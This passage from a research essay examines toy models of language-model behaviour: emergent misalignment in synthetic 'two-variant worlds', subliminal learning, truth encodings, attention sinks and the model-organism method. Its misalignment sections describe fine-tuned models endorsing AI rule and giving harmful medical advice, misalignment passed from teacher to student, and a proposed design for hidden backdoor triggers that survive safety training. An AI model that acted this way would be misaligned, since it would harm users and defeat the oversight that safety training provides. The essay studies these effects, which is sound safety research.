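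A better control would be a source with no tree, made of independent hidden variables that each switch at their own rate. Each variable's correlation decays exponentially, but a suitable mixture of fast and slow variables gives an approximate power law. An experimenter could try to match both β and γ to those of a random hierarchy model and compare the learning curves. According to Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, the slopes should be equal as long as the networks use the available context well on both sources. A clear difference would mean that the nesting affects learning in a way the two exponents don't capture.

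## Replacing meaning with arbitrary symbols to study misalignment

Toy sources can also help explain why language models misbehave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes gave answers endorsing rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. One explanation, based on meaning, is that the model's training data included a lot of text about malicious people, and fine-tuning on bad code makes the model act like one of them. Another, based only on form, is that fine-tuning changes the rule that determines the model's answers, and any such change, harmful or not, would spread to other prompts.

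Experiments on language models show that the content of the training data matters. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields. The topic and format of the data are therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. The formal explanation could still be right, because a model that already gives correct advice has little to change when it trains on more of it. A better test would compare two kinds of answer that differ but are both harmless.

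### Building one example

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote a generator with this property. It separates the topic of a prompt, which they call its domain, from what the model has to do with it, which they call its task. In simplified form, it builds an example like this:

1. The domain has 16 hidden steps, each standing for an idea, and a graph that gives the probability of moving from one step to another. The generator takes a random walk of three to six steps, say 4, 25, 46.
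2. Each step has its own small context-free grammar, which expresses it in two to five tokens. If the rules for step 4 are S → k A or m n, and A → p q or r k, the step can appear as "k p q", "k r k" or "m n". Suppose the generator writes "k p q" for step 4, "b c" for step 25 and "f g h" for step 46.
3. The generator puts a label for the task in front, say "z w". The network sees only "z w k p q b c f g h", with nothing to mark where one step ends and the next begins.
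4. The task's rule selects the answer. In the last-or-first task, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first. The generator writes the chosen step afresh and adds an ending that belongs to the task, say "y v". Variant 1 could then be "f d y v" and variant 2 "m n y v".

Both answers are coherent and neither is better. Askin and colleagues simply call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned.

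They built two worlds of this kind. World 1 has 5 domains and 6 tasks, and World 2 has 10 domains (two of which they kept out of all training) and 12 tasks. Each combination of a domain and a task is a cell. In each world they trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights, in three stages:

- **Pretraining** used both variants in every training cell. Variant 2 made up 60% of the examples in World 1 and half in World 2.
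- **Alignment** used only variant 1, again in every training cell, for 3,000 steps.
- **Misalignment** used only variant 2 in a single cell, for 10 steps in World 1 and 8 in World 2.

The last stage used at most 160 examples. The network had already learned variant 2 in pretraining, so this stage mainly changed which of two familiar answers it gave. Δv₂ measures emergent misalignment as the percentage of variant-2 answers in a cell after the last stage minus the percentage before it. Answers that match neither variant count as incoherent.

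### How far the second answer spreads

In one World 1 experiment, the misalignment stage used the unique-or-repeated task in one domain. Variant 2 then became more common in most other tasks too:

| Task | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Δv₂ across the five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
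| Last or first | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or penultimate | Second and last steps | Penultimate and first steps | 11 to 21 |
| Extremes or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

Changing the domain made little difference, even when the new domain's graph had almost nothing in common with the trained one. This is not very surprising, because these rules depend only on the positions and counts of steps, so each task is the same in every domain.

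Askin and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to shared structure. They say the tasks with the largest increases all select a step by position or count, whereas the majority task is structurally distinct. Their own definitions make this doubtful. When no step has a majority, the answer to the majority task is the last step under variant 1 and the first step under variant 2. Because a step cannot follow itself, only walks such as A, B, A have a majority, and these make up a few per cent of all walks. In the rest, the majority task has the same answers as the last-or-first task, yet variant 2 spread to the last-or-first task and not to the majority task. In World 2, they trained variant 2 on the last-or-first task. Variant 2 then rose by an average of 37 points in that task and by at most about 5 in the majority task.

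In the last-or-first task, the network's answers also moved in an odd direction, from the last step to the first. The training had mostly taught it to answer with the last step instead of the first. This is because most walks repeat no step, and in those the trained task's variant 1 is the first step and its variant 2 is the last. So the change that spread was probably something closer to a general switch from variant 1 to variant 2, not a preference for a position.

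A further experiment supports this idea. Askin and colleagues found a single direction in the network's activations that separated the aligned network from the misaligned one in the trained cell. When they added a large multiple of this direction to the aligned network's activations, variant-1 answers fell from 96% to 23% across all 30 cells, and nearly all the other answers were variant 2.

The alignment stage could have created such a switch. Pretraining used a separately chosen variant for each example, so it did not link one task's variant 2 to another's. Alignment then suppressed variant 2 in all the tasks together, and one shared change in the network could have caused much of that suppression. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the majority task hardly changed.

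World 2 tests similarity in a more graded way. Four of its tasks divide the 64 steps into two sets of 32. Variant 1 is the first step in the walk that belongs to set 1, and variant 2 is the first that belongs to set 2. The experimenters trained the model to produce variant 2 on one of these tasks and tested it on the other three, whose versions of set 1 shared 28, 24 and 16 steps with the original. They also varied the similarity of the domains. Variant 2 spread further when either the tasks or the domains were more similar. It remained common in other domains when the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar domains.

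Each task has its own label and ending, so part of that drop may come from the new label instead of the new rule. Two random halves of the pool would share 16 steps on average, so the least similar task is unrelated to the trained one. The series could continue down to a task that shares no steps with the trained one, whose variant 1 would be the trained task's variant 2. A network that had learned to choose from a particular set would give variant 1 on this task, while one that had learned to switch variants would give variant 2.

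Askin and colleagues also found that variant 2 spread further across domains in tasks that the aligned network performed more accurately. They suggest that a network handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing that computation in one domain changes it in all of them. The evidence is a correlation across only six tasks, and accuracy was at least 88% in every cell. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as answer length, and the correlation was weaker once they allowed for how much the trained cell had changed.

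They did control the amount of variant 2 in pretraining, raising it from 32.5% to 100% and measuring how often the network gave variant 2 outside the trained cell. For the easiest task, this stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%, which relative to the rate in the trained cell was a rise from 20% to 37%. These figures appear to count all variant-2 answers, including any that the aligned network was already giving, so some of the rise may be left over from pretraining. There was no condition without variant 2 in pretraining, so the results don't show whether a completely new answer spreads the same way as a suppressed one.

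### The same design in natural language

Askin and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each combination of domain and task had 4,100 training prompts, each with a harmful and a safe answer. For example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether to stop taking it. The harmful answer encourages stopping, and the safe one refers the user to their doctor. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched a human's on 88% to 96% of a sample, depending on the task.

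Again, task mattered more than domain. Misalignment was usually highest on the task used in fine-tuning, and advice and tutoring transferred strongly to each other. Averaged over all twelve cells, the OLMo model gave misaligned answers 24% of the time after training on summaries and 63% after training on tutoring, while the averages for the three training domains were all between 45% and 48%.

In natural language, though, some tasks also leave more room for harm than others. It is easier to give a plausible bad answer to a question about a risky investment than to a request to summarise a passage. Askin and colleagues had a model rate how much room for harm each prompt left, and misalignment was more common on the prompts that left more. In the toy data, every prompt has a variant-2 answer, so differences in room for harm can't explain the task pattern there, and they are probably not the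 whole explanation in language models.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment depends on similarity. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper argues that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But a language model's representations reflect the meaning of a prompt as well as its form, so the correlation doesn't show which kind of similarity matters.

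### What the labels can and cannot explain

The toy worlds show that a narrow change in how a network answers can spread without any harmful content. Nothing in their data is harmful, because "misaligned" is only the experimenters' name for one of two answers, so they can't explain why training on insecure code leads to misogyny or why a model might favour harmful answers.

Askin and colleagues report no run with the variants swapped, in which alignment would train variant 2 everywhere and the last stage would train variant 1 in one cell. A swap would test whether the labels are as arbitrary as intended. For example, the last step of a walk may be easier to produce than the first because it is closest to the answer. World 1's pretraining data also contained more variant 2 than variant 1, so the effect of the last stage may have spread easily because it returned the network to the variant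 it had produced more often after pretraining. If the spread were the same after a swap, neither difference between the variants would be the cause.

Swapping the variants in half the tasks would test the idea of a general switch. Alignment would then favour variant 1 in some tasks and variant 2 in others. If narrow training still undid the alignment in every task, the switch would be between trained and suppressed answers, regardless of variant.

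The swaps could help to interpret an asymmetry in the language models, although neither would provide evidence about harm. Misalignment spread unevenly between tasks, whereas fine-tuning a misaligned model on safe answers from almost any one cell brought its misalignment close to zero everywhere. Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may be responsible. If a toy network were just as easy to realign, its training history would be enough to explain the asymmetry, even with no difference in meaning between safe and harmful answers.

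### Truth as a pattern among statements

Bad answers may tend to appear together in human text, unlike in the toy worlds' pretraining data. For example, a page that contains one false claim may be more likely to contain another. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues investigated whether this pattern could explain why many language models represent true and false statements differently enough for a linear classifier (one that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold) to tell them apart.

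Each sequence has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. "Correct" means only that the generator usually pairs that attribute with that subject, so a network can learn the pairing from frequency alone.

If the first attribute is wrong, the second will be random too. When there are many attributes, a predictor that uses this saves up to h(ρ) bits per sequence, where h is the binary entropy. That is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

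Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a one-layer transformer without MLPs, whose attention gives equal weight to all the tokens so far. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of subject x, and let e and u be the vectors that represent a token as input and as output. Training leads the network to do two things:

- For a subject x, it subtracts the subject's own vector and adds the output vector of the correct attribute.
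- For an attribute y, it adds the vector of the subject to which y belongs and subtracts the attribute's own output vector.

If all these contributions have strength 1, the subject and attribute together add

$$\zeta = -e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y.$$

For "France, Paris" all the vectors cancel, so ζ is zero. For "France, Rome" four separate vectors remain, so ζ has length 2. A linear classifier still can't use this difference in length to separate true pairs from false ones. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no weighted sum can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

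The next operation, layer normalisation, solves this by dividing the vector by its length. At the first attribute, the vector consists of the token's own component and a position component, each of length 1, plus half of ζ. Its squared length is 2 if the statement is true and 3 if it is false. After normalisation, the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false one, so a threshold between these values separates true statements from false ones. The same effect at the second subject makes the network more confident in its next answer when the first statement is true.

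They then trained every part of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. As in the simpler model, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

The role of co-occurrence is less certain. The fully trained network did not learn to separate true from false statements when every statement was true, but this condition removes both the false statements and their tendency to occur together. Isolating the effect of co-occurrence would require a control, missing here, with the same number of false statements scattered independently. Co-occurrence can't be necessary for the mechanism in general, because the simpler network with fixed attention learned the separation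 even when it trained only on true statements.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that, according to the article, did not happen, so a true sentence such as "The companies did not merge" can describe an event labelled false.

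Ravfogel and colleagues also tested pretrained models. In Llama-3-8B, a correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between activations for true and false sentences to one layer tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. During Pythia-6.9B's training, knowledge of facts rose sharply at first, while the separation of true from false developed more gradually, roughly as in the toy model. However, the team found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. The results from pretrained models therefore support the toy model's predictions about behaviour better than they support its mechanism.

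### Traits carried by meaningless data

In subliminal learning, the training data appear to have no relevant meaning, but the model may already have learned a lot of meaning before it is trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports a similar case with cats, in which students gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

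Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that experiment with 100 random seeds. The network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, of which ten represent the digits 0 to 9 and three have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Despite training on no digits or labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds.

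The shared starting weights are central to the theoretical explanation. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights from learning digits, and let J contain the derivatives of the three meaningless outputs with respect to the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's meaningless outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce the squared difference, the student's first gradient step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

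$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, for any input image. If the two networks start from different weights, their outputs differ before the teacher has learned anything, and matching the teacher's outputs no longer moves the student along Δ. The starting weights also matter because this training never changes the last-layer weights for the student's digit outputs. Those weights keep the random values that the teacher started with.

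The proof covers only a single step. Kitkana and Arora measured the rest of training and found that the student's updates also pointed towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, though only very slightly. They then removed that component from each update. The student matched the meaningless outputs just as well, so it didn't need the component to learn its assigned task, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Some loss of accuracy was expected, since the intervention removes whatever directly improves digit classification, but the fall to 10% shows that no indirect effect replaced it. Every student began with the teacher's starting weights, so the experiment doesn't test students that start from different ones.

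Language models seem to have a similar restriction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, although Askin and colleagues cite a report of transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love an animal mostly adds a single vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. When they removed the vector from the teacher during generation, almost none of the preference reached the student. Students also learned random vectors, but acquired no recognisable trait from them. A vector taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher, which suggests that the traces in the numbers are model-specific.

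The numbers therefore carry a statistical trace, and the student's existing weights turn it into a preference for owls. If a model has already been trained on language, replacing the words in its fine-tuning set with arbitrary symbols is not enough to remove meaning from the experiment. The experimenter also has to start from random weights, as Askin and colleagues did in their toy worlds.

Their language-model experiments suggest that a student can learn misalignment from a teacher even when the training text has little to do with it. They gave a student the correct reference solutions to 2,000 mathematics problems and trained it to match a misaligned teacher's next-token probabilities. The student gave misaligned answers to medical and sports questions 22% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. The rate was 72% when the text was the teacher's own answers to general prompts,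 with harmful answers removed. The text affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the misalignment came from the teacher's probabilities.

### Hidden triggers

The forum proposal was prompted by hidden triggers that survive safety training, but nobody appears to have published a toy version trained from scratch. The two-variant worlds would need only a small change to include such a trigger. Pretraining could use variant 2 whenever a particular symbol appeared in the prompt and variant 1 otherwise. Alignment could then train the model on variant 1, using prompts without the symbol.

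If the trigger still worked after alignment training, that would prove little, because the alignment data would not have trained the network to respond differently to the symbol. A more informative test would include the symbol in the alignment data for some domains and check whether the trigger stopped working in the others. Repeating the test with a different trigger for each domain would show whether the network had unlearned its response to one symbol or to triggers in general.

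## Testing whether a toy result holds in large models

A controlled experiment on toy data can show what caused a behaviour in the networks that the experimenter trained. A large language model may behave the same way for a different reason. Researchers can check this in four ways, each more demanding than the last:

1. See whether the large model shows the behaviour at all.
2. See whether the behaviour changes in the same direction when the same property of the data changes. Askin and colleagues did this with their paired experiments, in which task mattered more than domain both in the toy worlds and in language models.
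3. See whether the large model uses the same internal mechanism.
4. Measure a quantity in real data, put it into the theory from the toy, and see whether it predicts the result. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slopes of learning curves on real text in this way.

A result can pass a harder test without passing the easier ones. For example, the learning-curve predictions were fairly accurate even though nobody had identified the mechanism by which those networks learned to use longer contexts.

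### Errors in remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the simplest memory tasks. A flip-flop string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after w (write) goes into memory, the bit after i (ignore) is random and irrelevant, and the bit after r (read) must match the one in memory. So w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0 is a valid string, but w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 isn't, because the last write stored a 1.

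They trained networks on strings of 256 instructions, with 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads, then tested them on strings with 98% ignores and on strings with 10% ignores. The training generator can produce any of these strings, but some are very rare. In the training data, the chance that the previous 100 instructions include no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With 98% ignores, 1% of instructions are writes, so the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

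Transformers could seem perfect on new strings from the training generator but made scattered errors on both other kinds of string. The error count varied between random seeds and even between checkpoints of the same run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of its 100 runs. Distance alone can't explain the transformers' errors, because in strings where 10% of the instructions are ignores, the last write is usually one or two instructions back. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer positions cut the errors about tenfold but never eliminated them.

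Liu and colleagues also turned the task into sentences in which Alice switches a light on and off while Bob eats fruit. They gave these to existing language models, with worked examples in the prompt. Models with 10 billion parameters or more could do the task but made rare errors, which became more frequent as the sequences got longer.

Large models show similar behaviour, but the cause could be different. In the toy experiment, the LSTM succeeded on the same data, which is evidence that the transformer architecture caused the errors. Liu and colleagues plotted the errors of five language models, but all five were transformers, so this comparison is missing. A model trained on ordinary text might also fail because a few examples aren't enough for it to pick up the task.

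They suggested that the same errors cause hallucinations in which a model contradicts text in its prompt, but their experiments didn't test this. One way to test it would be to collect cases where a large model makes this kind of mistake, artificially increase its attention to the relevant sentence, and see whether the mistakes disappear. If they persist, they probably have a different cause.

### A design choice tested on real text

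The instalment of *Physics of Language Models* on architecture went further by making the same change in toy experiments and in real pretraining. Allen-Zhu changed the network instead of the data, adding what he calls Canon layers, which mix into each position's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at a few neighbouring positions.

He tested them on five synthetic tasks. One measures reasoning depth. Its prompt lists links in random order, such as C → B, A → F and F → C, and the model must name the item a given number of links after another without writing out the steps in between. In this example, the item three links after A is B. Canon layers reportedly increased the reasoning depth of transformers by 200 to 400%. With them, models using gated linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, could follow four links instead of one.

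Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Three of the findings from the synthetic tasks held:

- Canon layers brought a transformer without any position encoding up to the level of one with a standard encoding.
- They also brought gated linear attention up to the level of Mamba2, which is a state-space model, a type of network that carries a fixed-size memory along the sequence.
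- Removing Mamba2's built-in short convolution, which does much the same job as a Canon layer, brought it down to the level of gated linear attention.

The real-text runs could not test the improvement in reasoning depth at this scale, because every model failed at two links. For instance, the models could not work out a person's birth year from the statement that she was born in the same year as someone else, even when the text gave the other person's birth year and was only about 100 tokens long. Accuracy also varied by 2 to 4% between random seeds, while the differences between architectures were often only 1 to 2%. The runs therefore support the larger differences between architectures but provide no evidence about reasoning depth, the ability that improved most in the toy. Allen-Zhu describes preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion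 tokens, as closely aligned with the earlier results.

### Similar accuracy, different mechanisms

Models can perform a task equally well in different ways. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. For example, after A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the right answer is 3. With 32 pairs per prompt, a transformer reached 100% accuracy, a state-space model called Based reached 99%, and another called Mamba reached 91%.

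To find the mechanism, they replaced the relevant key in the list of pairs, so that the network could no longer find the answer. They then copied one activation from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If the probability is 0.9 with the original prompt, 0.1 with the altered one and 0.7 after copying the activation, the share is 0.75.

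An induction mechanism links each value to its key as the network reads the pair, so copying the activation at the value's position should restore the answer. Arora and colleagues found that this worked in the transformer and in Based. In Mamba, they restored the answer by copying the activation at the final, repeated key instead. Mamba retrieved the value directly at the last step without linking the pairs in advance, a difference they could not have found by measuring accuracy alone.

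They then made the task more like language by generating the pairs with a probabilistic context-free grammar, so that keys and values were no longer always adjacent. In one version, with a small vocabulary and long rules, Mamba was more accurate than the transformer (92% against 81%). Each architecture still relied mainly on the same mechanism as before, so even the ranking by accuracy can change without a change of mechanism.

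The study also attributes Mamba's success to its short convolution. Allen-Zhu reached a similar conclusion about Mamba2 by removing the convolution, on both synthetic tasks and real text. Two groups reached this finding using different tasks, which makes it more convincing than either result alone.

All the networks in the associative recall study were small and trained on synthetic data. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent blog post without peer review, reports that Llama-3.1-8B also builds algorithms, but not the ones that a toy network had learned.

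### Attention sinks

The most thorough comparison of mechanisms concerns attention sinks. Many attention heads in large language models put most of their attention on the first token, even when it only marks the start of the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reproduced this with an artificial copying task.

Each string begins with a start token. A Markov chain then generates the characters, using transition probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. Three common characters (t, e and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the generator copies the character before the trigger instead of sampling from the chain, so "he" is followed by another "h".

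Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character, which the model had to copy. At any other character, it attended mostly to the start token and added very little to the prediction, because the start token's value vector (the information a head takes from a token) was tiny. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions, which came from the MLP. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

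A dormant head still has to attend to something, because softmax makes the attention weights add up to one. Suppose the start token has an attention score of α and each of the M other tokens has a score of zero. The start token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}.$$

With 100 other tokens, this is 1% at α = 0, 92% at α = 7 and 99.5% at α = 10. The rest of the weight brings in irrelevant information from the other tokens. When α is large, this interference is proportional to e^(−α), and the loss it causes is proportional to its square. Training therefore increases α more and more slowly:

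$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t + \text{constant}.$$

Ten times as much training adds only about 1.15 to α, but it cuts the interference to about a third.

Training also shrinks the start token's value vector, because a large one would distort the predictions when a head gives that token most of its attention. As the vector shrinks, attending to the start token does less harm, which strengthens the sink further.

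If this explanation is right, the sink should disappear when the weights no longer have to add up to one. Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a ReLU function, which allows all the weights to be zero. No sink formed, and the network still learned both parts of the task.

They then looked for the same pattern in large models. In Llama 2-7B, one head attended mostly to the start token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Removing the head's output made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia text. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, so it serves as an illustration, though they report that the behaviour of many other heads also depends on context.

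The study of training used saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B. In one layer, the share of attention going to the first token and to full stops rose quickly to over 90%, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank, as in the toy model. The evidence on whether the attention score grew logarithmically was inconclusive. Most of these measurements used a single input, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", so they don't show how much the process varies between texts.

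Other work supports the view that softmax contributes to attention sinks in real models. Guo and colleagues cite a concurrent study that prevented sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters by replacing softmax with a sigmoid. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a later design with a gate on each head's output, which lets a head contribute nothing without needing a sink.

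However, the mechanism that produces attention sinks differs between large models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three components: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position encoding, and structure in the weights that produce the keys. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each component is not needed in at least one other model that still has sinks, so no single circuit produces sinks in all models.

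*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears at the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large. The copying task also produced such large vectors, but only in networks with at least three layers. When Guo and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution from one of these networks, the large vector and the sink in the middle layer both disappeared. For Llama, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports only that the two appear together, which is weaker evidence of a causal link.

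The start token is not always the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found that MLPs in the middle layers create another class of sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that training with high learning rates and substantial weight decay (a penalty on large weights) leads to stronger sinks.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks serve as empty positions for heads that have nothing useful to attend to, as in the copying task, or as places where a model stores information for later use. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks that look alike can reflect different computations. The copying task explains well why a head might develop a sink, but it doesn't predict which components of a given model will produce it, and some sinks may have another function.

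### Mechanisms that exist only because of the toy

A network trained on toy data can also learn tricks that are of little use on real text. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, the generator drew six random letters and repeated them three times, as in ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The experimenter trained very small transformers without MLPs on these strings, expecting them to develop induction heads. Some heads copied earlier letters, but others lowered the probability of recent letters, and the direct path from input to output lowered the probability of repeating the current letter.

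This makes sense for these strings because, once the first six letters have appeared, the next letter is almost certainly one of them. The current letter follows itself only about 1 time in 26, while each of the other five follows it about 1 time in 5. A network that can't determine its exact position in the block can therefore improve its predictions by ruling out the current letter. In a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens, ruling out a few of them would help far less.

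The trick failed on valid but rare strings with doubled letters, such as AABBCC repeated, where the loss was 65 to 86% higher than average. Two of the networks had similar losses on ordinary test strings (1.24 and 1.40) but continued unfamiliar strings differently. After XYZRSTABCDEF, one strongly favoured repeating the first six letters, while the other slightly favoured the last six.

A control experiment could vary the block length, use a larger alphabet and make doubled letters common. Any mechanism that disappears under these changes is probably an artefact of the original data, and researchers shouldn't expect to find it in a large model.

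An explanation can also fail on unfamiliar data, even for the network it describes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained a two-layer transformer on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the network by reducing the vectors that determine its attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four, as researchers often do to make a network easier to interpret. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

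Another simplification put all of a head's attention on its highest-scoring position. The simplified version matched the original well on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. This simplification therefore overestimated how well the network would generalise, whereas the earlier one underestimated it. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

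A toy network usually differs more from a large language model than these simplified networks did from their originals. Close agreement on typical text is therefore weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. Researchers should also compare them on inputs unlike their training data.

### The same behaviour instilled in different ways

Model organisms are closer to deployed systems because researchers make them from real language models, but the way researchers instil a behaviour affects what they find inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two language models with about 1 billion parameters each, using seven training techniques. They made 96 more by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs.

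Most existing model organisms are made with a separate round of fine-tuning after all the other training. Such narrow fine-tuning can leave traces so strong that the change in a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text reveals what the fine-tuning data was about. Szablewski and colleagues compared this standard approach with a more realistic one, in which they mixed the examples of the unwanted behaviour into one of the original model's later training stages.

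They then applied four interpretability tools to the models, including the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations directly into next-token predictions. How much the tools revealed depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the researchers had generated the data. Much of this variation remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The more realistic training and distillation often made the behaviour harder to interpret.

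This also matters for toy experiments, because a small network that learns a hidden trigger from scratch may differ internally from a large model that acquired one during ordinary training, even if both respond to it in the same way. However, the study measured how well tools could interpret a behaviour, which could differ between two models that use the same mechanism. It also covers only small language models, so the effect of training method could be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

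### Criticisms of toy models

One criticism is that explaining a toy network is a different kind of problem from explaining a large model, not just a smaller one. A researcher who trains a network on brackets or coin flips already knows a good solution and could write it as a short program, so explaining the network means recognising a familiar algorithm. Nobody has such a program for most of what a large language model does, so success on toy problems, however many, may be weak evidence that the same methods will work on a large model.

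This is a serious objection to using toys to show that interpretability tools work. It is a weaker objection to using them to find the causes of a behaviour, because knowing the solution lets the experimenter measure exactly what a network has failed to learn. But it still applies when researchers move from toys to large models. A network may learn a neat mechanism in the toy because the toy data has a neat solution.

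Another criticism is that researchers develop elegant hypotheses on toy models and never check them on the language models they set out to understand. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urges his field to analyse problems that matter, rather than choosing only toy problems to illustrate a method and hoping that someone else will use it.

Potts also defends the field's practical record, crediting the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models such as Based and H3. H3 is a less straightforward example, though, because in the associative recall study, which Potts co-wrote, it did badly on the task and did not use an induction mechanism. An insight from one architecture can evidently inspire a useful design that works differently.

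Defenders of toy models often appeal to biology. Mendel discovered patterns of inheritance in peas, which he could cross and whose traits he could count. Cancer researchers test drugs on mice because mice allow controlled experiments, even though many drugs that cure mice fail in people. Small networks also allow experiments that would be impossible or too expensive on a large model.

How well the analogy works depends on what the toy and the large model have in common. Philosophers ask how model organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains. Mice and people share much of their biology through common ancestry. A toy transformer and a language model share attention, gradient-based training and next-token prediction, but not their data. Findings about architecture might therefore transfer more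 easily than findings about data. The results on softmax and Canon layers fit this idea, but there are too few of them to establish it.

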